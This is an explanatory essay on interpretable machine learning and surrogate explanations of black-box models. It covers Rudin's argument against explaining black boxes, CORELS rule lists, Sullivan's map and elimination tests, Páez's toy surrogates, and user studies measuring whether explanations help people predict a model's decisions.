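If a readable surrogate matched the lender's network on every possible borrower, the lender could use the surrogate instead of the network. If the two ever differ, the surrogate is wrong about the network for at least one borrower. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses this dilemma to argue that such explanations "must be wrong". For decisions with serious consequences, such as bail or medical treatment, she wants people to use a readable model from the start.

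### Wrong somewhere, but where?

Suppose the lender's tree agrees with the network on 90% of borrowers. Then about one explanation in ten is wrong, and a borrower can't tell whether hers is. Rudin concludes that the borrower can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the network either.

The analyst is in a better position, because she can run both models on the same application and set the tree aside if they disagree. But the tree may reach the same decision as the network for different reasons, and this check won't reveal that. Rudin's example is ProPublica's surrogate of COMPAS, which used race although COMPAS itself may not depend on it. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

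Her dilemma applies only to a surrogate that stands in for the whole target. The local formula for borrower E was exactly right for debt payments between 20% and 30% of income, but no lender could use it to assess everyone else. It might also be true that more late payments never lower anyone's score, but knowing this about the network isn't enough to calculate a single score. An analyst can therefore make correct statements about a network without making it redundant, as long as she limits them to what she has checked.

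Rudin also objects that a surrogate leaves people with two models to troubleshoot and doesn't simplify the first. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per defendant. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one. For a model with three inputs, the figure would be about 3%.

### Starting with a readable model

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its rates of correct and false predictions on data from Broward County were similar to those of COMPAS.

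A program called CORELS found these rules by minimizing

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

When λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule removes errors on at least 1% of the cases. Unlike most tree-growing programs, CORELS is guaranteed to find the best list under its formula. It took less than a minute on the Broward data.

Rudin argues that readable models usually do about as well as complex ones when the data form a table with meaningful columns. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, describes a similar result by Jung and colleagues on 165,000 decisions about whether to release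 defendants before trial. A checklist with two inputs, age and previous failures to appear in court, did as well as random forests that used 64 inputs.

The lender has this kind of data, so it should at least try a readable model. A surrogate could be a way to get one. On all four tasks, TREPAN's trees, which were fitted to neural networks, were more accurate than trees grown from the real outcomes. If the lender made its decisions with such a tree, any disagreements between the tree and the network would no longer matter.

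The choice is harder in other fields. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that readable models can't adequately handle many real problems. It also cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can read it. Rudin thinks designers can build some readability into image models without losing accuracy. But nobody has a readable model that can do the work of a large language model.

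Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the organization using the opaque model has to prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. That would be very hard. CORELS can show that no better rule list exists for a given dataset and formula, but it can't rule out other kinds of readable model. Rudin's weaker proposal, to make organizations report how accurate readable models are on the same task, would be easier to follow.

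Even a readable model may need explaining. *No silver bullet* points out that the reasons people read off such models can include irrelevant conditions. For example, the lender's tree accepts borrower A after checking that A has fewer than two late payments and spends at most 40% of income on debt. But everyone with fewer than two late payments scores 10 or 30, both below the cut-off of 40, so A's debts made no difference to the decision. A computer can quickly find and remove such conditions from a tree or a rule list, and the resulting explanation is exact.

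### Maps and ideal gases

Some philosophers reply that science relies on useful falsehoods. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites the London Tube map, which straightens the lines, and the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they didn't interact. She describes Fleisher's argument that LIME simplifies in much the same way, by keeping only the inputs that made the difference to a decision.

Sullivan agrees that being false doesn't disqualify an explanation, but she thinks comparing a method to the gas law has to be justified. Physicists can derive a more accurate equation by adding correction terms, and show that these are tiny when the pressure is low and the temperature high, so they know in advance when the simple law will fail. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, it is off by about 0.5% at normal atmospheric pressure and about 5% at ten times that pressure.

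Her example of a failure is a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution built by RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This distorted the answer to a question that people were using the model to settle, because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. RIVM later removed the assumption.

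A surrogate doesn't come with correction terms. The analyst knows only how large its errors were on the cases she tested. For averages over large groups that is enough, since the surrogate can be wrong by at most r/√p, and the comparison with the gas law works well. No such limit exists for slopes or single decisions, so for these she has to check the target itself.

Sullivan suggests two tests that a surrogate might have to pass:

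- **Map:** the surrogate and the target give the same output for every input.
- **Elimination:** if someone removes any of the inputs that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, the target's decision stays the same.

Either test can be relaxed so that it only has to hold with some minimum probability. A surrogate can pass one test and fail the other. For the network that computed 10 + 8 × late payments, the surrogate 10 + 8 × letters gave the right score for every real borrower, so it passes the map test on the lender's records. But the surrogate treats late payments as irrelevant, and the network does not. The network refuses a borrower with four late payments and four letters, who scores 42. If the analyst changes the late payments to zero and leaves the letters alone, the network's score falls to 10 and it accepts the borrower, so the surrogate fails the elimination test.

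Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied the elimination test to LIME or SHAP. She thinks both may fail it, partly because people have built models designed to keep these methods from revealing the most important input. In one comparison she cites, the best method agreed with its target model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse.

She finds a different risk in explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision. Such explanations can be true of the target and still mislead, because someone has to choose which of many changes to mention. A change that is easy for E to make may not address the main reason E was refused.

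Whether an approximation is safe also depends on who uses it. The gas law is safe partly because its users know roughly where it becomes inaccurate, whereas a borrower given three reasons for a refusal doesn't know what the analyst left out.

### Understanding as an ability

Páez defends simple surrogates without relying on the comparison with scientific idealizations. Scientists use some simplifications only until they have better mathematics or faster computers, but no one will add the detail back to a surrogate, because that would recreate the target. Other simplifications keep only the factors that make a difference. Páez doubts that surrogates do this either, because several equally accurate surrogates may use different inputs.

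He argues instead that people understand a model if they can use it successfully and work out what it would do in other circumstances. A surrogate is valuable if it helps them do so. He calls short rule lists and small trees "toy surrogate models", and sets conditions for them:

- The inputs must be things that the user recognizes, such as age or income.
- The surrogate must approximate the target to a reasonable degree.
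- User studies must show that people can understand it.

The formulas in the stroke audit, with a median of 128 terms, would probably fail the last condition. How close counts as "reasonable" depends on what the user wants to do.

The formula based on letters fails Páez's standard if understanding a network means knowing what it would do with different inputs. The formula gives the wrong answer when only the late payments change. Páez and Rudin should therefore both reject this surrogate, although they disagree about whether surrogates can provide understanding at all.

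Páez suggests that patients could use Bastani and colleagues' tree to choose changes that lower their risk of diabetes, such as reducing their cholesterol. But someone who read the tree this way could easily go wrong, because in one branch a fungal nail infection also led to a prediction of low risk. Páez acknowledges that toy surrogates don't supply the causal knowledge that patients need.

### One question or nine?

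Some researchers make the more modest claim that all the questions current explanation methods can answer come down to how to represent the model as a simple function of inputs that people understand. This means approximating the model and sometimes also translating its inputs. A loan form needs little translation, but for an image classifier, someone has to translate the brightness of individual pixels into things like ears and wheels.

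They reach this conclusion by ruling out two other questions. The first is what distinguishes reliable borrowers from unreliable ones, which is a question about the world. The second is how the network came to treat late payments as it does, which is a question about its training, and most methods examine only the finished network. The remaining question is how the network tells borrowers apart.

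We can check this against the nine groups of user questions in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*. Questions about how a model works overall fit the claim well. "Why was E refused?" and "Why wasn't E accepted?" fit it too, as long as the simple function uses the same inputs as the network.

Three other groups of questions don't fit the claim. They cover what happens if an input changes, what would produce a different result, and what could change without affecting it. An analyst can answer these by running the network on altered applications, without finding a simple function. The claim would hardly rule anything out if a single before-and-after comparison counted as a very small function. The last three groups are about the model's performance, its training data and the scope of its output, so the user needs test results and documentation to answer them. The claim is therefore a good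 description of what surrogates do, but too narrow for explanation methods in general.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, also define understanding in terms of abilities. One is the ability to predict what a model will do, which researchers can test directly but rarely do. Páez cites a survey of papers on counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a result. Only 36 of the 117 papers included a user study.

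Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how accurate an explanation has to be. They showed 200 people curves and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The "AI" was a simple rule that put a curve in A if the researchers had added a peak to it and in B if they had added a dip. Random wiggles made the peaks and dips hard to spot, so each curve came with highlighting that was supposed to show where to look. For some participants the highlighting was in the right place, and for others it was partly off to one side. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Someone guessing at random would get 50% right on average.

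| Share of highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Explanations that were 70% correct were nearly useless, while the difference in results between 100% and 85% correct explanations could be due to chance. Even with perfect highlighting, many participants did little better than guessing, so improving a surrogate's fidelity may not help if people can't use what it shows them. Some participants predicted the model's behavior well but described the wrong pattern, which suggests that predicting a model and explaining it are separate abilities. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to how accurately they predicted the model only when the highlighting was fully correct.

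Baer and colleagues used artificial explanations, not a surrogate fitted to a real model. The errors also differed from those that worry Rudin. Each explanation in the 85% group was slightly wrong, whereas a surrogate with 90% fidelity may be right for nine people and completely wrong for the tenth.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) gave 236 people the details of houses and an AI's estimate of each price. One group got no explanation. The other three each got one type: scores for the importance of each input, a single example of a change that would alter the estimate, or a range of such changes. People who saw ranges estimated the true price more accurately than those with no explanation. People who saw scores or single examples did not do significantly better than those with no explanation, and the three types of explanation did not differ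 significantly.

The participants then saw new houses without the AI's estimate or an explanation, and had to guess what the AI would predict. None of the earlier explanations made a significant difference. Röber and colleagues treat the earlier improvement as a sign that people understood the model better, but people could also have improved by staying closer to the AI's estimate. Guessing the AI's predictions tests understanding more directly.

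In the last part, participants chose between the AI's estimate and their own. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanations, except when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so trusting the AI was usually a good choice, but the same trust could do harm with a worse AI.

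Neither study asked people to find or correct a model's mistakes. There is some evidence that bad explanations make people worse at catching errors or doing the task themselves. Baer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with help from an AI. Incorrect explanations lowered their accuracy, especially among non-experts.

Bastani and colleagues' study of graduate students is closer to the lender's case, because it used real surrogates of their diabetes forest. Páez reports that the students answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. But comparing two surrogates doesn't show how much either helps.

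The best type of surrogate may also depend on who is using it. In *Adaptation of AI Explanations to Users' Roles*, Delaunay, Galárraga and colleagues (2023) outline a study that would compare surrogates based on input importance, examples and rules among users such as developers and subject experts. They say nobody had made this comparison before, but they report no results. The difference between users could be large, because a developer who sees a strange rule about nail infections can test it on the model, while a patient might believe it.
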